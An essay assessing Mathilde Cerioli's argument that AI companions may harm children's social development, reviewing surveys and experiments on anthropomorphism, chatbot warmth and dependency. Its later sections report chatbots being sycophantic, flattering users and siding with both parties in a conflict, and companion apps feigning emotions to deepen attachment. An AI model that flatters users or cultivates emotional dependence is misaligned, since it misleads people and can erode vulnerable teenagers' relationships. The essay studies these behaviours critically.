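# Mathilde Cerioli on AI companions and children's emotional and social development

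## Who Mathilde Cerioli is and what the argument claims

Mathilde Cerioli is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects children's thinking, emotions and relationships. She started out as a clinician in child neuropsychology and wrote a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal on using board games and video games to improve children's cognitive functioning. She described this path in Pixel Parenting's *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026), a podcast interview for parents. She is now chief scientist of everyone.AI, a nonprofit she cofounded, according to the OECD. With the Paris Peace Forum, which runs a yearly diplomatic conference, she helped launch a coalition on AI and children called iRAISE. Its partners include 11 governments, UNICEF, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Seton Hall Law. Under the name Mathilde Neugnot-Cerioli,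 she wrote *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (2024) with Olga Muss Laurenty. It reviews developmental research and also draws on consultations with 15 experts. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) narrows the subject to ages 13 to 18. Later in 2026, she wrote *Mapping of GenAI impacts on child development* with Daniel Hipp of the nonprofit Children and Screens, in response to a G7 call for scientific advice.

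Much of this work concerns chatbots that act like friends. Cerioli worries that they may take up time and attention that children would otherwise give to people. In her view, children learn empathy, social skills and independent judgment from being with people.

### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a chatbot app designed to form a relationship with its user, such as Replika or Character.AI. Vosloo and Aptel (2025) define the term in almost the same way in *Beyond algorithms*, an article for UNICEF. ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots built to answer questions and do tasks, though a lonely fifteen-year-old can still confide in one.

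Cerioli thinks this difference between products is a poor guide to risk. She told Pixel Parenting that some teenagers barely use companion apps for company, while others use general-purpose chatbots only for that. She compared a child who spends two hours having a chatbot quiz them on schoolwork with a child who spends fifteen minutes a day unloading their feelings onto it. The second child spends less time with the chatbot, but that habit may be the sign that something is missing at home or among friends. In the 2026 report, Neugnot-Cerioli locates the risk in "the interaction pattern that repeats over time" more than in the product's label.

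One practical reason to agree with her is that a rule covering only companion apps would miss a great deal of private, emotional use. In the Pew figures she cites, 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, far more than use any other chatbot. The drawback is that a pattern of interaction is harder to check than a product label, which anyone can read, because it is recorded in conversation logs that the companies hold and that researchers can rarely get, as Cerioli complains.

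### How many teenagers use chatbots this way

AI use is now common among young people. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. The most common uses were looking things up (57%) and getting help with schoolwork (54%), while only 16% had used one for casual conversation. In Europe, around seven in ten children use some form of generative AI, often because it was added to an app they already had, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026).

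Two surveys by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, come closer to Cerioli's subject. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions specifically. Robb, a coauthor, has published the definition respondents were shown, which excluded homework helpers and assistants "that just answer questions". A teenager who confided in ChatGPT could plausibly have answered either way. About three in four respondents had tried a companion, and 33% used one for social interaction or relationships, a category that runs from practising conversations to romance. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers AI of every kind and is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of these, 86% had used AI and 67% had used a chatbot.

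On the podcast in June 2026, Cerioli said that "half of the kids" now use these models for emotional support, and later that "50% of teen" do, but the surveys do not support that figure.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | US teenagers, 13–17 | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| CSBA, on the 2025 companion survey | US teenagers, 13–17 | Use AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
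| Futurism, on the same survey | US teenagers, 13–17 | Use AI companions at least a few times a month, for any purpose | Over half |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users, 9–17 | Have ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users, 16–17 | Have ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 48% |

The figure of "half" probably comes from the count of regular companion users, which includes teenagers who only wanted entertainment. Cerioli correctly distinguished the two groups in her 2026 report, where she wrote that about half of teenagers report regular use and that "a sizable subset" report use for social interaction and emotional support. She seems to have conflated them in conversation.

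The 48% among older teenagers is the best support available for her number, but it leaves out those who never use AI. Including them lowers the figure to roughly 44% of everyone aged 16 or 17. It also counts anyone who has done this even once. Among AI users of all ages in that survey, 13% discuss feelings or personal problems with AI weekly or more often.

Cerioli put the claim more loosely in OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026), a panel discussion, where she said that at least one in two teenagers use AI as companionship "once in a while to ask more personal questions". That is defensible if personal questions include health, since 57% of the AI users in the 2026 survey had asked about their health or body, although asking about a rash, for example, is hardly companionship. She also said that researchers were not asking about emotional use in their surveys two years earlier.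 This weakens her claim that such use has grown very fast, because there is no earlier figure to compare with. The gap between Pew's 12% and the later 37% is not a reliable measure of growth either, because the pollsters used different wording and counted different groups.

Cerioli's argument doesn't depend on the higher figure. Twelve percent of American teenagers is still many children, and her concern is with heavy use, which could badly harm a minority without being typical. Her argument is harder to reconcile with the 2026 survey's finding that only 5% of the children surveyed would go to a chatbot first with their feelings or personal problems, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend.

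### The argument in four premises

Cerioli has not set out her case as a numbered argument, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Children learn social skills through experience, above all during sensitive periods, when the brain learns certain skills most readily.
2. Children respond to chatbots socially, even when they know that no person is there.
3. Chatbots give children less friction and less reciprocity than people do.
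4. Heavy use of a chatbot as a friend or adviser displaces practice with people.

She concludes from these that such use may weaken a young person's social skills and independence, but not that teenagers should avoid chatbots. In her view, a teenager who is stuck in a quarrel with a friend uses a chatbot well by asking it for three ways to handle the quarrel and then trying one with the friend. She objects when teenagers take every question to the chatbot and stop asking parents, friends and teachers.

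### Do social skills depend on experience in sensitive periods?

In the 2024 report, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty distinguish two ways experience shapes the brain. Experience-expectant learning relies on input that practically every child receives. Genes set up the visual system, for example, but it needs light and images to finish developing. Missing that input can cause lasting damage. Babies whose congenital cataracts block their sight in the first months of life may have trouble processing what they see even after surgeons remove the cataracts. Experience-dependent learning covers skills that vary with each person's life, such as playing an instrument, speaking several languages or excelling at a sport. Practice changes the connections in the brain, and someone who never practises simply does not acquire the skill.

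Timing also matters because the brain has sensitive periods, when it takes in a particular kind of experience quickly and deeply. Afterwards the same learning is slower or less complete. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty give the example of second languages, which become much harder to learn after about 17. They also cite children who grew up in orphanages with very little social contact. Researchers found changes in these children's white matter, the fibres that connect regions of the brain, and lower IQ scores among those who had not moved to a richer environment before the age of two.

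These findings are good evidence that sensitive periods exist, but it is less clear how far they apply to a teenager who uses a chatbot. The most frightening example, the cataract case, involves experience-expectant learning. According to the same report, AI is likely to act mainly on experience-dependent skills, a different kind of learning, and in 2026 Neugnot-Cerioli also describes many adolescent social skills as experience-dependent. Cerioli could reply that the developing brain expects human company as it expects light. That may well be true of infants, but a cataract can shut out nearly all useful visual input, whereas a teenager who talks to a chatbot every evening still has classmates, teachers and usually a family.

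The orphanage studies have the same problem of dose. The critical age in them was also two, long before most children use a companion app, and when the critical period for one ability ends is weak evidence of when it ends for another. The studies measured white matter and IQ, not whether someone can settle an argument or notice that a friend is upset.

The Abecedarian Project of the early 1970s, which the 2024 report also cites, is more relevant. Researchers gave one group of children from poor families better nutrition and a more stimulating environment, and compared them with a group who didn't get either. The enriched group had higher IQ scores and did better into adulthood. The comparison group did not live in orphanage-like conditions, so a partial difference in environment did matter here. But the difference was large, came early in life, and combined food with stimulation, and the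 project tested the effect of adding something good. We can only guess whether taking away some hours of ordinary friendship at 14 would do comparable harm.

Cerioli needs evidence of how a partial loss of human contact affects social development, and none of these cases supplies it. A moderate cut may have no measurable effect if children need only a sufficient amount of human company, but it does moderate harm if every hour of practice counts. Studies of extreme deprivation cannot show which is true, because they cover only the most severe losses of contact.

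The argument about adolescents draws on different research. Between the ages of roughly 12 and 20, the brain prunes little-used connections and insulates the rest, which makes them faster. The limbic system, which handles emotion and reward, matures before the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, impulse control and weighing risks. Adolescents can therefore reason well in calm conditions but still choose badly when a reward or an audience is present. Over the same years, they turn from their parents towards their peers and become more sensitive to how others react to them. Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that their brains are "primed for social cues".

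All this makes it plausible that what peers say and do matters more at 14 than at 40, and it helps explain why an always-available, approving chatbot would appeal to teenagers. But it does not show that a teenager who gets somewhat less feedback from peers ends up with poorer social skills as an adult. To connect the two, Cerioli cites research on learning from feedback, in which a reaction that contradicts what a teenager expected prompts them to revise their assumptions, and the weight young people give to such feedback keeps changing through adolescence. This mechanism is reasonable, but the studies behind it concern learning in general and did not follow teenagers who spent some of their time with a chatbot instead of friends.

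She sometimes applies the idea of sensitive periods too broadly. On the podcast she said that the brain is still developing from birth to 25 and that children in that span are going through sensitive periods. The 2024 report defines a sensitive period as a specific window for a specific kind of learning, so continued development alone does not qualify. If every year up to 25 counted, the term would no longer identify a time of special risk.

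A modest version of the premise holds up well. Social skills improve with practice, and adolescents get a lot of it and have strong reasons to care how it goes. The stronger version, that missed practice leaves a lasting deficit, rests mostly on evidence from children who were deprived of almost everything.

### How Cerioli made the 2026 report

Because there is little direct evidence on adolescents, Cerioli based *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* largely on expert judgment. She first asked product teams at AI companies which decisions about young users they found hardest. They wanted to know how human a chatbot's persona should be, whether to limit the length of conversations, how often to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and what to do when a teenager mentions suicide. She then consulted specialists in child development, mental health, education and online safety. The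 report lists 17 of them, including the media scholar Sonia Livingstone and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with a note that being listed does not imply agreement with the conclusions.

The next step was the iRAISE Lab, a two-day workshop for company staff, child-safety groups and academics. After a round of talks, small groups took realistic messages from teenagers, such as one about a fight with a friend, and wrote replies a chatbot might give, some cool and practical, others warm and intimate. They compared the replies and mapped where they agreed, which produced a set of proposed limits for users under 18. In October 2025, Cerioli took the approach to the Paris Peace Forum for a discussion with the French government, UNICEF, youth representatives and companies including OpenAI and Google. She moderated the public panel and lists a speaker from each of those two companies on it.

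OpenAI and Google make the chatbots in question. Their presence makes it more likely that someone will act on the proposals, but it also lets them influence how the problem is framed, especially since the project started from the industry's own questions. Cerioli reports that the consultations and the workshop converged on the same dangers, but part of that agreement may come from the same people talking to one another. Of the seven people who gave the workshop's opening talks, one was Cerioli and five were specialists she had already consulted.

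Cerioli acknowledges that the workshop results "do not establish causal proof of long-term outcomes", that the invented replies may not match what real products produce, and that young people and governments had too small a part in the process. She adds that most research on the subject consists of surveys and short studies, and that a new model can make a finding obsolete within months. *The Child Development Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy brief from the Society for Research in Child Development, similarly describes the evidence on children and adolescents as "still catching up" with the products. Cerioli argues for acting anyway because, by the time a long enough study had settled the question, the chatbots it examined would no longer exist and children would already have grown up with them.

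## Why children form bonds with chatbots

Cerioli's second premise is that children respond to chatbots socially even when they know no person is there. This is easier to test than her claim about sensitive periods, because researchers can change how a chatbot talks and measure how people react.

### Anthropomorphism, parasocial relationships and attachment

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or a mind, to something that is not human. It can last a few seconds, as when someone swears at a printer, and need not involve affection. A parasocial relationship is a bond that feels social to one side but that the other side cannot reciprocate. The two usually occur together with a chatbot, but teenagers who feel close to a singer they have never met have a parasocial relationship without anthropomorphism, since the singer is human.

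Psychologists use the word "attachment" in two senses. The ordinary sense is an emotional bond. In the theory of the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, it means the tie that makes an infant seek a particular caregiver when frightened or hurt, and explore more freely when that person is near.

Cerioli uses "attachment" to mean the bond a child feels. In the 2024 report, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty compare a child whose social robot breaks with a child whose pet dies. They note that owners grieve more for a pet they were more attached to, and that people who humanise their pets tend to be more attached to them. They cite research that examines chatbots "through the lens of attachment science", and add that bonds may intensify under distress, which is close to Bowlby's thinking. But when they discuss conversational agents, they don't name him or argue that a chatbot takes over a caregiver's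 role. This makes the claim more modest and easier to defend. A fifteen-year-old can miss a chatbot badly without depending on it as a toddler depends on a parent, so we can learn little about that bond from research on infants and their caregivers.

### Why a chatbot seems to have a mind

Cerioli takes her explanation from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), three psychologists who asked in *On Seeing Human* why people humanise some things more than others. They proposed three factors:

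- Elicited agent knowledge: people know human minds better than any other kind, so they use what they know about people to interpret everything else. Eyes or a voice can be enough to set this off, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*.
- Effectance motivation: people want to understand and predict what happens around them, and an intention is a convenient explanation. Cerioli's example is a car that won't start on a morning when its owner is late. It is oddly reassuring to think that the car did it on purpose, because the alternative is that it could break down at any time.
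- Sociality motivation: people want company, and those who lack it are more likely to see a mind in something that isn't human.

Chatbots encourage anthropomorphism because they use language, work in ways that are obscure to nearly everyone, and reply at any hour. Children are also more prone to it than adults, according to the research that Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty review, and a voice encourages it more than text does. Companion apps encourage it further. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), an interview for UNICEF, Firmino describes apps that send users "selfies" and voice notes and talk about their own emotions.

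Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that children love a favourite stuffed animal so strongly because they imagine that it has a whole inner life. Children have bonded with toys for a very long time, and few people think it harms them, but Cerioli says a chatbot differs because it confirms what the child imagines. A child has to invent a stuffed animal's side of the conversation, whereas a chatbot produces sentences about what it wanted to talk about or how it feels, which look like evidence that it has an inner life.

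She adds that adolescents are especially susceptible because they are sensitive to social cues. That is plausible, but the experiments below don't test it well. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, found no link between age and anthropomorphism among 11- to 15-year-olds, and in the longest experiment, adults formed bonds.

### Why models sound like friends

Cerioli thinks developers made general-purpose chatbots this sociable unintentionally, and she gives two causes. First, models learn from human writing, much of which is about how people relate to one another. Second, companies ask human raters to choose between possible answers, then train the model towards their choices. Raters tend to choose the answer that feels more social because it is more pleasant in the moment, whether or not it would be good for someone over months of use.

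Some evidence supports this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In their experiment, people liked a warm chatbot best at the start, which is roughly when raters judge it. But the researchers did not compare models before and after training on such ratings, so they offer this training only as a possible explanation. It also doesn't explain companion apps, whose makers want a relationship to form, as Cerioli points out.

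Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often general-purpose chatbots behave in human-like ways. They defined 14 such behaviours, from saying "I" to claiming to have a body, and tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another language model played the user in 960 five-exchange conversations with each chatbot, and three more models labelled the replies. All four chatbots showed a similar pattern. Relationship-building behaviours, such as empathy and validation, were the most common, and they were more frequent when the simulated user was looking for friendship or life coaching than for help planning a trip.

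For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's first reply. A company that checks only single replies would therefore miss much of what a teenager sees in a real conversation. The exact frequencies matter less, because the researchers wrote the opening messages to prompt these behaviours, for example by asking what the chatbot had enjoyed as a child.

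In one experiment, 1,101 adults chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini instructed to show either many human-like behaviours or few. They rated the version with many 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. This supports Cerioli's view that anthropomorphism is partly a design choice, but the experiment changed many behaviours at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

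### The same advice in two styles

In one exercise at the iRAISE Lab, the groups tried to keep the advice the same and vary only the style. A teenager writes that they have had a fight with their best friend, who gets jealous when they talk to other friends. Both replies advise talking when the two of them are calm. Both supply the same words to use: that the teenager cares about the friendship, also wants to talk to other people, feels pressured by the jealousy, and would like to work out together what would help. Both recommend a clear boundary if the problem continues. The rest differs:

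| | Cooler reply | Warmer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | None expressed | Says it is "really sorry" and "that hurts" |
| Backstory | None | "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" |
| Relationship | None implied | "I'm here with you" |
| Next step if stuck | Talk to a trusted adult | Tell the chatbot what the friend said and plan the next message together |

The groups consistently judged the warmer reply riskier. During the workshop, they sorted such differences into three categories. Anthropomorphic cues, such as "I'm sad", suggest that the chatbot has an inner life. Relational cues present the chatbot as part of the user's relationships, by promising to be there, inventing a shared past or inviting the user to keep talking. Feedback dynamics are how the chatbot handles disagreement and approval. They hardly differ between the two replies in this example, because neither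 flatters the teenager. This third category proved too broad because it mixed a supportive tone with agreement and flattery. Neugnot-Cerioli later replaced it with interactional cues, which cover how the chatbot behaves from moment to moment, and limited relational cues to explicit statements about the relationship.

Neugnot-Cerioli writes that both versions direct the teenager to trusted support if needed, but only the cooler one mentions an adult. The warmer one instead invites the teenager to come back to the chatbot. This makes the comparison flawed, because the groups may have been reacting to that difference, or to the chatbot's invented adolescence, more than to its sympathy. A chatbot could say that a fight sounds painful and then suggest talking to a parent.

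Cerioli argues that young people learn from a chatbot's manner what kind of relationship they can have with it. She compares this to how most people, after a bad day at work, would call a friend rather than their banker because of how each has responded to them before. A reply that begins "I get it, girl, been there before" does more to encourage confiding than one that says the situation sounds difficult, even if both go on to make the same two suggestions.

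### What young adolescents prefer

Kim and colleagues tested a similar contrast on 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every participant read two short conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime". In the transparent version, it is still kind, but it says that AI has no feelings and talks about what students in general experience. In both versions, the chatbot encourages the student to speak to the group.

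Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. These percentages exclude 31 others, most of whom did not want to chat with either. With them included, about 60% of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot. Parents also preferred it, but by a smaller margin (53.4% to 28.8%).

| Adolescents' average rating, out of 5 | Relational | Transparent |
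|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant. If so, companies could make chatbots less warm without making them seem less helpful, which matters for policy. But the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. A safer conclusion is that the study leaves open whether adolescents find the cooler style less helpful.

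Cerioli puts most weight on the finding that vulnerable adolescents were especially drawn to the relational style. Those who preferred it had more stress, more anxiety and poorer family relationships (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average) than those who preferred the transparent style. Their peer relationships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles, but not significantly worse than those of the transparent group. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

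The word "vulnerable" may be too strong here. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot scored 51.3 on anxiety, which is close to average, while those who preferred the transparent one scored 44.9, which is unusually calm. The calmer group also had only about 35 members. Because Kim and colleagues measured everything at one time, they cannot tell whether unhappy adolescents seek out warmth or whether something else explains both.

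The study is not fully independent of Neugnot-Cerioli's work, though she presents it as independent support. Pilyoung Kim was one of the specialists she consulted and gave a talk at the iRAISE Lab. The researchers did register their plan publicly in advance, which limits how far they could pick convenient results.

The bigger limitation is that the adolescents only read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else. Finding a chatbot appealing after a few minutes of reading is very different from having a bond with it.

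### What happens over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues come much closer to measuring a bond, though in adults. They randomly assigned 2,028 people in the UK to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity towards or away from a trait. Its five strengths ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

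After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Users of the warm versions also showed more attachment. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew over the month. They felt better understood, by 10 points, although that feeling weakened with time. They also placed the chatbot 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, the largest of these differences.

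Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level. People seemed to find the most effusive version off-putting.

Over the month, about 23% of participants became sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues regard this as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one in every 11 when personal conversations with a warm version are compared with political conversations with a cold one. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

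Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's style can cause a bond to grow. But the effects were modest, and the average participant still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. The results only partly fit Cerioli's comparison with the banker. Participants were fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version, at an average of 68 out of 100, and warmth added only about 2.5 points. Style affected how people saw their relationship with the chatbot much more than what they were willing to tell it, so teenagers may still confide in a cool, businesslike chatbot.

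### Knowing that it is a machine

Cerioli accepts that many teenagers know a chatbot is not a person. But she says a teenager can know this and still feel that it is someone, and that the feeling can be stronger during a conversation. She told Pixel Parenting about a girl who spent 20 hours of a weekend talking to an AI companion, became alarmed and stopped. The girl knew it was not human but grieved anyway, because she had told it things about herself that no one else knew. She also felt too ashamed to tell anyone.

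This is one girl's story, but the adult experiment suggests the same thing. Most participants did not believe AI is conscious, but many were still sad to stop. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Some of that may be politeness, since people also said goodbye to the coldest version, but they were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation.

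If people can bond with something they know is a machine, reminding them that it is one may not weaken the bond much. Kim and colleagues did find less closeness when the chatbot said it had no feelings. But that version of the chatbot also dropped the affectionate language, so either change could explain the result.

*Me, Myself and AI* (2025), a report by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, found that 35% of children who had used a chatbot said it was like talking to a friend. Neugnot-Cerioli gives this figure as a share of all children aged 9 to 17, but only 64% of the 1,000 children surveyed had used a chatbot, so the share of all children is closer to 22%. A newer poll for the phone company Vodafone, which The Star reported in *Third of children who use AI chatbots consider tech to be a 'friend'* (2026), similarly found that 31% of users aged 11 to 16 would describe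 the technology as like a friend.

Internet Matters found that 50% of vulnerable children who used chatbots said it was like talking to a friend. The survey counted children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. Internet Matters also reports that 16% of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they wanted a friend, and that 15% of all child users would rather talk to a chatbot than to a real person. These smaller groups are the ones Cerioli should worry about, because children who say a chatbot is like a friend may only be describing its tone.

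A chatbot's warmth may also help. A teenager who fears being judged might tell a kind chatbot about a problem they have told nobody else, then take its advice to speak to someone. Some parents in Kim and colleagues' study chose the relational style with lonely or anxious children in mind. A cold chatbot can also hurt people. In the adult experiment, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

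The iRAISE Lab listed how much empathy a chatbot should express as a question for further research. Kim and colleagues came close to testing this, since both of their chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group. But they asked readers which chatbot they preferred, not which one would make them more likely to have that conversation.

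## How agreeable chatbots may affect empathy and social skills

Cerioli's third premise is that chatbots give children less friction and less reciprocity than people do. Social friction includes disagreement, rejection, negotiation and repair. It is often unpleasant, but Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that it is a useful part of development.

### How friction teaches

Neugnot-Cerioli gives the example of a teenager whose friend says, "I hate when you do that." The teenager learns that the habit annoys the friend, which isn't the reaction they expected. Psychologists call the gap between the expected and actual reactions a prediction error. In her account, this error prompts the teenager to revise the belief behind the behaviour and then to stop the behaviour.

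Researchers often write this kind of learning as an equation:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate is how much weight the learner gives it. The outcome can be social, such as a smile, a compliment or being left out, according to the review *Developmental Changes in Learning*.

Suppose a teenager likes teasing a friend and expects the friend to enjoy it, at 0.8 on a scale from 0 (the friend hates it) to 1 (the friend loves it). The friend objects, so the outcome is 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, the expectation falls to 0.6, and two more objections lower it to about 0.34. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kind of learning an agreeable chatbot could interfere with.

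Cerioli cites two reviews in support, neither of which tests chatbots. In *Social learning across adolescence*, Hofmans and van den Bos (2022) write that people are generally more prone to peer influence in adolescence than at any other stage, and more likely to update their beliefs because of what others do or say. *Experience-dependent neurodevelopment of self-regulation in adolescence* (Meredith and Silvers, 2024) is about self-regulation, which means managing one's own emotions and impulses. Cerioli cites it for the claim that many of these skills depend on experience and that some friction is useful.

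Social feedback does not always make people revise their beliefs faster, either. In one kind of laboratory task, participants learn which choice is usually rewarded, and then the researchers reverse the rule. *Developmental Differences in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* reports that both children and adolescents stuck with the old choice more often when the feedback was social, possibly because social feedback creates stronger associations that are harder to undo. If so, a friend's objection might stay with a teenager for years, even if it was unfair.

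### What a sycophantic reply changes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user regardless of merit. Cerioli says it depends partly on how the user phrases the question. A teenager who has quarrelled with a friend can ask a chatbot why the friend acted that way, or why they themselves might be wrong. If the teenager instead writes that the friend always does this, that they hate it, and that the friend is not a great friend, the chatbot may simply agree.

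This could interfere with learning in two ways. If the teenager tries out jokes on a chatbot that praises all of them, the expectation rises from 0.8 to 0.85. If the friend has already objected and the chatbot calls the friend oversensitive, the teenager may give the objection less weight. With a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the expectation falls only to 0.76.

Cerioli's example is of the second kind, so the friction with the friend remains. The friend still objected and may object again. The chatbot has replaced the person the teenager would otherwise have complained to, who might also have taken the teenager's side.

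Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared advice from eight models with advice that people had given on the same problems. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people, and offered emotional validation in 76%, compared with 22% for people. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster in 42% of cases on average. Individual models ranged from 18% to 65%, so developers have some control over how often this happens. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

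In a later version of the paper, which comes closer to Cerioli's example, the researchers gave models both sides of the same conflict in separate conversations. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it was not in the wrong. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the same kind of paired accounts to compare the ordinary chat window with the interface that programmers use. As its title indicates, sycophancy differs between the two, so benchmark results from the programming interface may not match what a teenager sees in the chat window.

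### Whether agreement makes people less willing to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on American adults with an average age of 38. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

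| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right, after a sycophantic reply | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

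A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either result in the table. This matters for Cerioli's proposals because it suggests that a chatbot's warmth and its tendency to agree with users are separate problems. A company could remove phrases such as "I'm here for you" and its chatbot could still make teenagers less willing to apologise.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, an important weakness that the researchers acknowledge. The difference could therefore come partly from criticism making people more apologetic, not only from agreement making them less so.

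Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 adults, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but this one casts serious doubt on the claim that agreement alone distorts how people see a quarrel. The right comparison for a teenager depends on what they would have done without the chatbot, since a blunt friend might have told them to apologise, but with nobody to ask they would have heard no criticism.

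Ibrahim and colleagues found a different effect over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Afterward, users of the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people and were no less willing to admit they might be wrong. In another of their experiments, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

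These effects are small, and the participants were adults. They point to a slightly different harm from the one Cerioli emphasises, in that people may keep their social skills but come to find friends disappointing. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, similarly worries that teenagers who are used to instant replies and constant validation may come to expect the same from friends and partners. She and her coauthors call this "maladaptive relational learning", according to the university's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. Ha is one of the contributors Neugnot-Cerioli lists, so her agreement is not fully independent.

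### Why it matters that a chatbot never needs help

Friends both give and receive support. Cerioli told Pixel Parenting that a chatbot is never in a vulnerable position, so it never brings a child a problem that the child can help with. The child receives comfort but doesn't practise comforting anyone. Cerioli thinks supporting a friend can feel even better than being supported. She also says that friends will not confide in someone who never confides in them, so a teenager who confides only in a chatbot may hear less about their friends' troubles.

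Companion apps can imitate need, and some already talk about their own emotions. A child could practise kind words on one, but nobody would feel better as a result, and the child could not learn whether those words would have helped a real person. Cerioli opposes giving chatbots these features, and does not want one to tell a returning child that it missed them.

She is right about what chatbots lack. But this would harm children only if using a chatbot led them to help other people less often, which the sycophancy experiments did not measure. A teenager can confide in a chatbot and still look after a friend. The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that the sycophantic version of their chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions did.

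### AI toys and theory of mind

Cerioli makes a separate argument about AI toys for younger children, such as stuffed animals that hold conversations. She says children typically use these toys between the ages of four and eight, when they are learning to take turns and developing theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person thinks, wants or feels. In her view, a child can't develop theory of mind with something that has no mind. The toy also requires little of children. If they dislike what it says, they can shake it or change the subject, which a friend would not tolerate for long.

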